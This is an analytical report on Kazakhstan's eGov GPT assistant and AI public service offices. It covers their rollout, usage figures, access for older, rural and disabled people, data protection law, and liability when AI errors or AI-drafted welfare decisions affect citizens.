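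Many people may not need the assistant. According to PrimeMinister.kz, Madiyev said in 2025 that users could replace a driver's license "in just two clicks" and that the main services were also available in popular fintech apps. Someone who already knows how to find a service gains little by describing the problem in a chat. The assistant is more useful to people who don't know what to apply for, who may be a small group that needs a lot of help. The number of successful applications by first-time users would be a better measure of how well it serves them than total uptake.

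### Inside a digital office

The government is offering eGov GPT to people who visit a Public Service Center in person. Брынюк (2026) reports in *В Казахстане открываются AI ЦОНы*, based on ministry information, that terminals with the assistant take up 70% of the floor in a digital office. Consultants work in another 20%, and the remaining 10% is a classroom where staff teach people to use digital services.

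The office in Shymkent has no service managers behind desks. Visitors sit at large screens with fast document scanners nearby (Масалёва, 2026, *Цифровой ЦОН нового формата открылся в Шымкенте*). A separate terminal lets them apply for an identity card or passport in a few minutes.

In Kostanay, the digital office occupies part of the second floor of the city's existing center. Visitors can get a certificate there in about five minutes, according to *Госуслуги - без проблем* (Тимофеев, 2026). The regional governor, Kumar Aksakalov, said at an opening that the assistant talks visitors through each stage from the application to the result. No official has published figures on how many visitors finish without a consultant.

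The ministry also plans to add 24-hour document lockers like those at existing Public Service Centers.

The first four offices had served more than 4,000 people by 11 August, or about 60 a day in total since the first one opened, although the other three opened later. The figure counts people served in the offices, who may not have used eGov GPT.

More self-service offices could increase the assistant's usage figures without making it more popular. If terminals start every session in eGov GPT and the ministry counts each session as a use, the total will include visitors who only wanted an ordinary form. Reporting terminal and phone use separately would prevent this confusion.

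### The spread from Zhezkazgan

The first digital office opened in Zhezkazgan, in the central region of Ulytau, on 4 June. The table shows the number of offices since then. The government's plan counts Kazakhstan's three largest cities as separate regions, for a total of 20.

| By this date in 2026 | Offices | Regions with an office | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 1 | 1 | Zhezkazgan |
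| 11 August | 4 | 3 | Turkestan, Astana, Satpayev |
| 23 September | 5 | 4 | Shymkent |
| 17 November | 9 | 8 | Oral, Petropavl, Karaganda, Taraz |
| 7 December | Not given | 12 or 13 | Kostanay and others |

The last row is uncertain because Тимофеев's article mentions "similar" offices in 12 regions, which may not include Kostanay.

Two months after Bektenov set the year-end deadline for every region, the government's schedule fell short of it. On 6 October, Madiyev reported five offices in four regions and said ten more regions would have premises ready by year-end, according to Время's *В Казахстане ЦОНы переводят на новый формат работы* (2026). The government told the other six, which by elimination are Abai, Akmola, Aktobe, Atyrau, Kyzylorda and Mangystau, to find funding and set opening dates. If the ten had opened offices on time and the six had not, 14 of the 20 regions would have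 had an office.

The offices have spread faster since then. Four or five regions opened their first office between 17 November and 7 December, about as many as in the whole period from June to early October. Arman Kenzhegaliyev, who heads the state corporation that runs the centers, said in Kostanay that the plan was still to cover every regional capital and large city by the end of the year. That would require another seven or eight regions to open their first office in the last three and a half weeks. A few will probably miss the date, but the offices are much closer to their target than the assistant is to its target of 150 services.

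It also depends on what the target is. According to PrimeMinister.kz, Bektenov ordered the completion of "the transformation of Public Service Centers into AI offices" in all regions, which, read literally, could mean every center. Madiyev and Kenzhegaliyev have reported progress by region or city. That standard is far easier to meet, because a region needs only one converted floor in one building.

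### Why visits to the centers fell

Officials describe the 30% fall in visits to Public Service Centers differently. Birbayeva compares visits in the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. PrimeMinister.kz refers to applications to the centers' operators, and Брынюк says contacts with operators fell by 30% over "recent years".

A visitor who prints a certificate at a center's terminal has not applied to an operator. The ministry says more visitors are serving themselves in this way, so visits may have fallen less than applications to operators.

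Whichever version is right, eGov GPT cannot have caused much of the fall. Operators provided 15.2 million services in 2024. At that rate, a 30% drop over half a year would be roughly 2.3 million services. People used the assistant 150,000 times up to August. Even if every use had taken place before July and replaced a trip to the counter, that would account for less than 7% of the drop. The digital offices contributed even less, since the first one opened less than four weeks before the end of June.

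Well before the assistant appeared, Madiyev planned to cut the centers' work. He said in PrimeMinister.kz's *Innovations in public services* in 2025 that ten services accounted for 80% of requests at the centers. The ministry would start by automating the replacement of identity cards, digital signatures and permits for migrant workers, then move on to registering vehicles, property and land. He wanted to halve the centers' load by the end of that year. A 30% fall measured from the first half of 2025 does not show whether he met that target, but it fits the plan well.

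Konyashkin said in August 2026 that the top ten services accounted for 79–80% of traffic. He was very probably talking about the centers too, because the two men's figures are so close.

Self-service in Kostanay Region grew without the assistant. Residents obtained more than 441,000 services by themselves in the first half of 2026, 259,000 more than a year earlier. That increase exceeds the number of times people had used eGov GPT nationwide by August. The region's new digital office had not opened yet, although an earlier kind of digital center had operated in the regional capital for several years.

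Some people stopped going to the counter because the service was no longer offered there. Since 13 April 2026, employers and migrant workers have had to apply for work permits online, according to eGov.kz's *Portal's news*. On 1 June, the centers stopped taking applications for technical passports and duplicate cadastral passports for real estate. NITEC reports that 41% of those applications came through the portal in 2025, up from 22.8% in 2021, so more than half were still made through other channels the year before the change.

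These two changes came too late in the half-year to explain most of the fall, but they show why the figure is a poor measure of satisfaction. Visits fall both when applicants find an easier way to apply and when they lose the only way they could manage.

### Older people and rural residents

In the opinion piece *Digital Government Should Not Leave People Behind*, Orazaly (2026), a reader of The Astana Times, argues that putting a service online does not automatically make it accessible. Someone comfortable with WhatsApp may still not know how to use a digital signature or find the right service. He is mainly concerned about older people and some rural residents, and wants every major digital service to have a simple alternative with human help.

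eGov GPT could solve part of this problem by finding the right service for a pensioner. She still has to log in, check the draft and sign it, and those steps may be what stopped her before. The assistant would be of most use to her if a consultant or relative helped with the signature and she could manage the rest.

The government's main response is to keep staff in the offices. Брынюк reports that consultants work in every digital office and that the classrooms are for visitors who want to learn. According to Zholbarysqyzy, Konyashkin promised a gradual change and said the new model took account of people who still need personal support. He also said that physical offices would stay open in cities.

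That promise is in tension with the plan to move popular services to what PrimeMinister.kz calls an "alternative-free online format". An online-only service can still be accessible if a consultant sits with the applicant and helps her apply, but that help must be available for that service in that office. A sign telling her to use her phone would not be enough. The ministry has not published a rule guaranteeing a consultant's help.

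A digital office in the regional capital is of little use to rural residents who live several hours away by road, and Kenzhegaliyev said the corporation would consider district centers only after the cities. Ordinary Public Service Centers still operate outside the capitals. In Kostanay Region, the authorities renovated the one in Tobyl this year and plan to repair others from 2027.

The government plans to connect more than 3,000 villages to high-speed internet by the end of 2027, which would bring the number on the fiber-optic network to over 5,000, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *Внедрение новых цифровых государственных услуг*. That implies about 2,000 villages have fiber now. Many villagers can presumably use mobile internet, and a text chat does not need a fast connection, but video identification or uploading a scanned document is more likely to fail on a weak signal.

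People also need a device to use the assistant. Madiyev put smartphone use at 90% of the population in 2025. The remaining one person in ten or so can use a terminal if they can reach one.

The state corporation has trained more than 18,000 people from rural communities in digital skills in 2026, according to Orazaly. Even if it trained that many every year, it would need over 50 years to reach a million. Orazaly suggests schools and libraries could teach people too, which seems more practical than relying on classrooms in city offices. He also wants the government to measure whether people can use services successfully, as well as how many services are online. The ministry could do this for eGov GPT by publishing completion rates by age and by town or village.

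### People with disabilities

In 2025 Madiyev promised that the modernized eGov would offer blind and visually impaired people voice and text navigation. He also promised more functions for guardians of people who cannot legally act for themselves. The published accounts of eGov GPT and the digital offices do not show whether either promise has been kept.

The assistant's voice input could help people who cannot see a form or have difficulty typing, and deaf people may prefer a written chat to the telephone line. Blind users also need to hear the whole draft before signing it, and may find it hard to line up a face scan without spoken instructions. At a terminal, screen height matters to people in wheelchairs, and a spoken reply can reveal private details to others in the room if the user has no headphones.

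When a guardian uses the assistant, it has to distinguish the guardian from the person they represent. If a man applies for a benefit on behalf of his adult sister, the form needs her data, his signature and evidence that he is entitled to act for her. A system that automatically fills in the account holder's details could easily enter his data instead of hers. Testers should include such cases, because the usual example of someone applying for herself would not reveal the problem.

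### Staff at the centers

Konyashkin said that the centers' employees would not disappear and that their work would move from processing documents to advising visitors. This could be a better job for some of them, but instead of entering data into a familiar system, they would have to find out what went wrong when a visitor used a machine, even if the visitor could not explain it.

The Times of Central Asia reports that the government has not said how the change will affect staffing. With fewer applications at the counters, the corporation could give each visitor more time or employ fewer people. The floor plan does not show which it will choose, because a fifth of the space can hold many consultants or only a few. Savings may be small at first, since people who can use eGov at home no longer come in, and those who still do tend to need more help.

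## Personal data, errors and legal responsibility

Kazakhstan rewrote most of its rules on AI and personal data in the months around eGov GPT's launch. People who use the assistant now have several useful rights, but the strongest apply only when no human takes part in a decision. Their protection is much weaker in the more common situation, where AI prepares a decision and a person approves it.

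### The rules and their dates

President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 November 2025. It took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"*. A companion law of the same date, *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), added Article 19-1, on automated processing, to the personal data law, *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013). The companion law's other changes to the personal data law also took effect on 18 January, according to a Russian-language text of the amended law hosted by ENPF, the state pension fund.

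The Republic of Kazakhstan's *Digital Code* (2026) took effect in July and prevails over other laws on digital matters (Article 2). Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan* gives the effective date as 12 July, while a 2026 post on Astana Hub's website gives 10 July. Another law, signed on 24 June, changed the personal data rules again, with most changes taking effect on 25 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026).

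| Rule | Article | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that a service uses AI | AI law, 21 | 18 January 2026 |
| Explain AI results that affect a user's rights | AI law, 16 | 18 January 2026 |
| No fully automated processing that changes a person's rights, except with consent or where a law allows it | Personal data law, 19-1 | 18 January 2026 |
| Answer objections to automated processing within three working days | Personal data law, 19-1 | 18 January 2026 |
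| Human review of fully automated decisions | Digital Code, 43 | July 2026 |
| Let people read a document before they sign it | Digital Code, 50 | July 2026 |
| Keep a register of data breaches | Personal data law, 23-2 and 27-1 | 25 August 2026 |

The AI law was in force when eGov GPT opened in April, but the Digital Code's right to human review took effect about three months later. The state's English texts are unofficial translations, so any argument that depends on a single word needs checking against the Kazakh or Russian versions.

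### What users can expect

The ministry can easily meet the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, since the assistant has GPT in its name. Article 7 of the AI law is more demanding because it entitles users to complete information about a system's characteristics and limitations. For eGov GPT, this would presumably include a list of its services and a rough error rate, neither of which the ministry has published.

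Under Article 16, people may also refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law obliges them to. A visitor to a digital office who doesn't want to use the chat should therefore be able to use an ordinary form or speak to a consultant. Article 6 bans discrimination by language, among other grounds, so it could become a legal problem if the assistant worked much worse in Kazakh than in Russian.

Under Article 17, owners classify their AI systems as minimal, medium or high risk according to what would happen if the system's operation were disrupted or ended. If eGov GPT went offline, people could still use the portal, which suggests minimal or medium risk. But an assistant that stays online and files the wrong applications can do more harm than one that stops working, because wrong applications are harder to notice than an outage. Official accounts of eGov GPT do not mention its risk class.

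The same article also classifies systems by autonomy. A system has low autonomy if a person always makes the final choice, and medium autonomy if it decides by itself but a person can correct or cancel the decision. eGov GPT probably has low autonomy as long as users approve every application.

Owners must review the risks at least once a year (Article 18). Outside quality audits are mostly voluntary. The AI law requires owners to get an audit if they want their system on an official list of trusted high-risk systems, and Article 100 of the Digital Code lets owners decide whether to get other quality audits.

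### Consent

The personal data law generally requires consent before anyone collects or processes a person's data. For data in state systems, people give consent through a state service that also notifies them when someone views or changes their records (Article 8-1). According to PrimeMinister.kz, this function in the eGov app lets people see who has requested their data and revoke permission with one click.

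Clicking to withdraw consent does less than that description suggests. Whoever holds the data then has 15 working days to stop processing it or refuse and give reasons, according to ENPF's text of the law. The state can also use records on its digital platform to provide public services without consent (Article 82 of the Digital Code) and can refuse to delete data it needs for that purpose (Article 41). Some of this is reasonable, since an agency that pays a benefit has to keep a record of who received it.

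Conversations with the assistant are a harder case because people tend to disclose more in a chat than a form requires, for example about an illness or a divorce. The personal data law bans processing more data than needed for the purpose, but it is unclear how this applies to information people volunteer. The ministry could settle much of this by publishing how long it keeps conversations and who can read them.

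### A wrong application and a missed deadline

Suppose a woman has until 30 September to apply for a benefit. On 23 September she describes her situation to eGov GPT, which prepares an application for a different benefit with a similar name, and she signs it. On 5 October the agency refuses it because she doesn't qualify for that benefit, and it is too late to apply for the right one.

The error happened in the chat, and the official who refused the application made no mistake. The ministry, the state company NITEC, the agency and the woman herself could all be asked to answer for the error. Article 8 of the AI law makes everyone involved in creating and operating a system responsible according to their role, but it does not divide the responsibility between them. Article 21 requires the owner or holder to ensure that the system's results comply with the law, but this may not help the woman,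 because an application for the wrong benefit is legal.

Article 24 leaves compensation to the Civil Code. Article 38 of the Digital Code makes owners and holders of digital systems liable for harm caused by their "unlawful actions (or inaction)", so under it she would have to show that one of them had broken a duty. Her best argument would probably be that the ministry or NITEC knew the assistant confused the two benefits and did nothing, even though the AI law obliges owners to identify such risks and act on them. This would be hard to prove without access to their test results.

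Their best defense would be that she signed. Under Article 50 of the Digital Code, signing software must let people read a document first, create the signature only after they explicitly confirm it, notify them afterwards and normally let them save a copy. If eGov GPT did all this, she had a fair chance to notice the wrong title. She would answer that she used the assistant because she didn't know which benefit to ask for.

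Her position might be different if she had confirmed the application only with a face scan. Under Article 47, biometric confirmation counts as "digital verification", which is not an electronic signature and does not guarantee that the content of a record is authentic and unchanged. But under Article 46, a proper identity check is sufficient evidence that somebody wants a public service. The state could therefore treat the application as hers even if she had never seen the full draft. Officials have not described what eGov GPT users see before they confirm, so it is unclear which of these rules would matter most.

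She would have several ways to complain:

| Route | What she could get | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation (AI law, 16) | An account of why the assistant chose that benefit, and the data it used | The user agreement helps determine how much she can learn |
| Object to automated processing (personal data law, 19-1) | An answer within three working days | It would help only if she noticed the mistake before the deadline |
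| Ask for human review (Digital Code, 43) | A specialist's second look | An official had already decided, and the refusal was correct |
| Appeal against the agency | Possibly a late application | This depends on the benefit's own rules and the general law on appeals |

She needs the agency to accept a late application, but neither the AI law nor the Digital Code provides for that. A simple rule would solve the problem. If the conversation shows that she asked for the right thing before the deadline, the agency should treat her as having applied on the day she asked.

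Such a rule would work only if the ministry kept the conversation. Article 77 of the Digital Code requires a log entry in a citizen's personal account whenever a system requests her data. That entry could prove that the assistant looked up her records on 23 September, but it would not show what she had typed. Keeping conversations for longer would help people who complain, but it would also mean more private information to protect.

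### Data on servers abroad

First Vice Minister Konyashkin's rule that government employees may not use AI models that process data abroad mainly concerns office work. In Birbayeva's August article, he said the country's own supercomputer now let officials safely use AI to summarize letters, analyze requests, prepare reports and translate. An official who pasted a citizen's complaint into a foreign chatbot would send the citizen's name and problem to a company that Kazakhstan's regulators may be unable to inspect.

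The article does not give the legal basis for Konyashkin's rule, but several laws have similar requirements. Article 12 of the personal data law requires databases of personal data to be located in Kazakhstan, and Article 82 of the Digital Code requires the same of the digital government platform. The rule is stricter than the general provision on transfers in Article 16 of the personal data law, which allows data to be sent to countries that protect it, and to other countries if the person agrees.

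Article 17 of the AI law is stricter still. Data with legally restricted access must go through "local" systems, which are trained and run on the owner's infrastructure without a connection to public networks. This requirement is hard to reconcile with an assistant that people reach by phone. The ministry could run the model on a closed network and pass messages to it through a protected gateway, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the article. The training condition is even harder to meet. Read literally, it would exclude any model first trained by a foreign company, such as Google's Gemma, even if the state ran it on its own computers. The ministry presumably reads the article less literally.

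Local hosting prevents a foreign AI company from keeping or reusing people's data, and it prevents a foreign supplier from suddenly cutting off the service. Where the model was developed matters less, because a model running on a closed network cannot send data back to its developer.

It offers little protection against an employee who looks up a neighbor, a criminal with a stolen password, or a database left open by mistake. It also does not limit what the Kazakh state does with the data.

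### Leaks and the official response

In January, Madiyev told the government that audits had found state institutions often violating information security requirements, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan tests AlemGPT AI platform for public services*. He reminded the heads of government bodies that they were personally responsible for leaks of citizens' data and called for stricter oversight. The article doesn't give the number of leaks or people affected.

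PrimeMinister.kz reports that the government has responded by introducing strict liability for leaks, and that a cybersecurity bill, then in parliament, would require state systems to undergo a resilience test every three years. That is a long interval for an assistant that gained 50 services in about four months. Madiyev also planned to amend the criminal and administrative offense codes to put Article 21 of the new Constitution into practice, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Protection of Citizens' Personal Data*. Article 21 guarantees legal protection against the unlawful collection, processing, storage and use of personal data. Tengrinews' *Protection of Kazakhstanis' personal data* adds that the plans include stronger state oversight and better handling of complaints.

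Security rules that took effect on 12 July address some of the weaknesses that remain with local hosting. According to Baker McKenzie, they include encryption, logs of operations on restricted data, and biometric checks on users of databases with more than 100,000 restricted records. With the biometric checks, a stolen password alone should no longer open such a database. According to a 2026 Astana Hub post on the June amendments, the law has also required masking since August, meaning that part of the real data is replaced with dummy values.

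The amendments also classify holders of data on 500,000 or more people as large and require them to tell the regulator when they start and stop processing personal data. The eGov portal has 30 times that many registered users.

An organization that holds personal data must notify the regulator within one working day of discovering a breach (Article 25 of the personal data law). The regulator has kept a register of breaches since 25 August. According to the Astana Hub post, cybersecurity centers report incidents directly to the regulator, so an organization cannot keep a breach off the register by not reporting it. The digital government operator then uses information from the regulator to notify the people affected through their eGov account, the app or a text message (Article 74 of the Digital Code). Article 74 sets no deadline for notifying them.

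Kazakhstan's data protection regulator is currently the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, according to Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026). The same ministry is behind eGov GPT, so if the assistant leaked data, the ministry would record the breach and supervise the response. It may well have the best technical staff for the job, but a regulator with no stake in the assistant's success would be more convincing.

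Lawyers have addressed their published comments mostly to companies. Morgan Lewis calls the new duty to notify the regulator burdensome for business and advises watching how the authorities enforce it. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) note in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that the AI law was the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc that includes Russia, so Kazakhstan's courts will find few precedents in the other member states when somebody sues over an AI error.

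Кусаинова (2026), in *Проблемы правового регулирования и перспективы совершенствования законодательства Республики Казахстан в сфере защиты персональных данных*, argues that AI and the analysis of large datasets have made data protection more pressing. *The law of the Republic of Kazakhstan «On artificial intelligence»* (2025), a paper in a law journal of Al-Farabi Kazakh National University, treats public education as part of implementing the AI law. This seems right, since people can't benefit from a three-day deadline for answering objections if they don't know they can object.

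### AI in social assistance

A mistake about a benefit can leave a family without money for food, whereas a chatbot that suggests the wrong certificate usually wastes an afternoon. The Times of Central Asia draws the same distinction. AI was already finding likely recipients of one-time holiday payments and drafting decisions for a local government body. From October, it was due to do the same for social assistance more widely.

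AI was already part of many welfare decisions by then. PrimeMinister.kz reported in August that agencies had used AI to assess housing and living conditions in 99,000 cases of targeted social assistance and to help establish disability in 151,000 cases. These 250,000 cases outnumber the 150,000 uses of eGov GPT reported at the same session. Another 12,000 cases involved the automatic provision of services, and these are the most likely to count as fully automated and so to carry a right to human review.

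The account omits error rates, appeals and how much the AI's assessment influenced decisions. If the assessment was decisive and wrong in only 1% of the welfare and disability cases, a hypothetical rate, the errors would have affected 2,500 people.

The government has a good argument for the design. Prime Minister Bektenov says people want results "without complex searches and applications", and those who most need help are often the least able to apply for it. According to PrimeMinister.kz, the Digital Family Card, a state system that has identified families in need since 2022, compares data on income, family and housing from more than 30 databases. Someone who qualifies receives a text message, answers "yes" and gets a voucher. El.kz's *Kazakhstan introduces Digital Code* (2026) reports that the ministry presents the Digital Code as both a foundation for this kind of change and a protection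 for human rights.

Keeping the final decision with a local official is a sensible safeguard, but it may also weaken the applicant's rights. Article 19-1 of the personal data law applies only to processing in which the body responsible for the data takes no part. Article 43 of the Digital Code covers decisions made "without human involvement in assessing the circumstances or approving the result". If an official approves a hundred drafts a day with one click each, the wording of Article 43 would allow the state to argue that a human was involved in every decision, but it would also allow an applicant to argue that nobody had assessed her circumstances.

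The AI law may not give applicants for social assistance a right to an explanation. It gives that right to "users", whom Article 1 defines as people who use the system to perform a task. The user of eGov GPT is the citizen, but in social assistance the user is the official. Article 7 refers to users about whom a system helps make decisions, which suggests that lawmakers had affected citizens in mind, but the definition does not clearly include them. Applicants can still rely on Article 9 of the Digital Code, which requires state bodies to give reasons for decisions they make with digital technology.

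The best evidence that officials check the drafts would be how often they change them. If officials in one district approved 1,000 drafts without correcting any, either the drafts were excellent or nobody was reading them. To find out which, a second official could decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the drafts.

The government also publishes the number of objections to online enforcement inscriptions, which are notarial orders that let creditors collect debts without going to court. PrimeMinister.kz reports more than 2.5 million orders and about 700,000 objections, or 28%. Debt collection differs greatly from welfare, so this percentage doesn't indicate how many people would contest a benefit decision. But the Labor Ministry could publish the same two numbers for decisions that AI drafts. To find eligible people whom the system missed, officials would also have to visit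 a sample of the households that it passed over.
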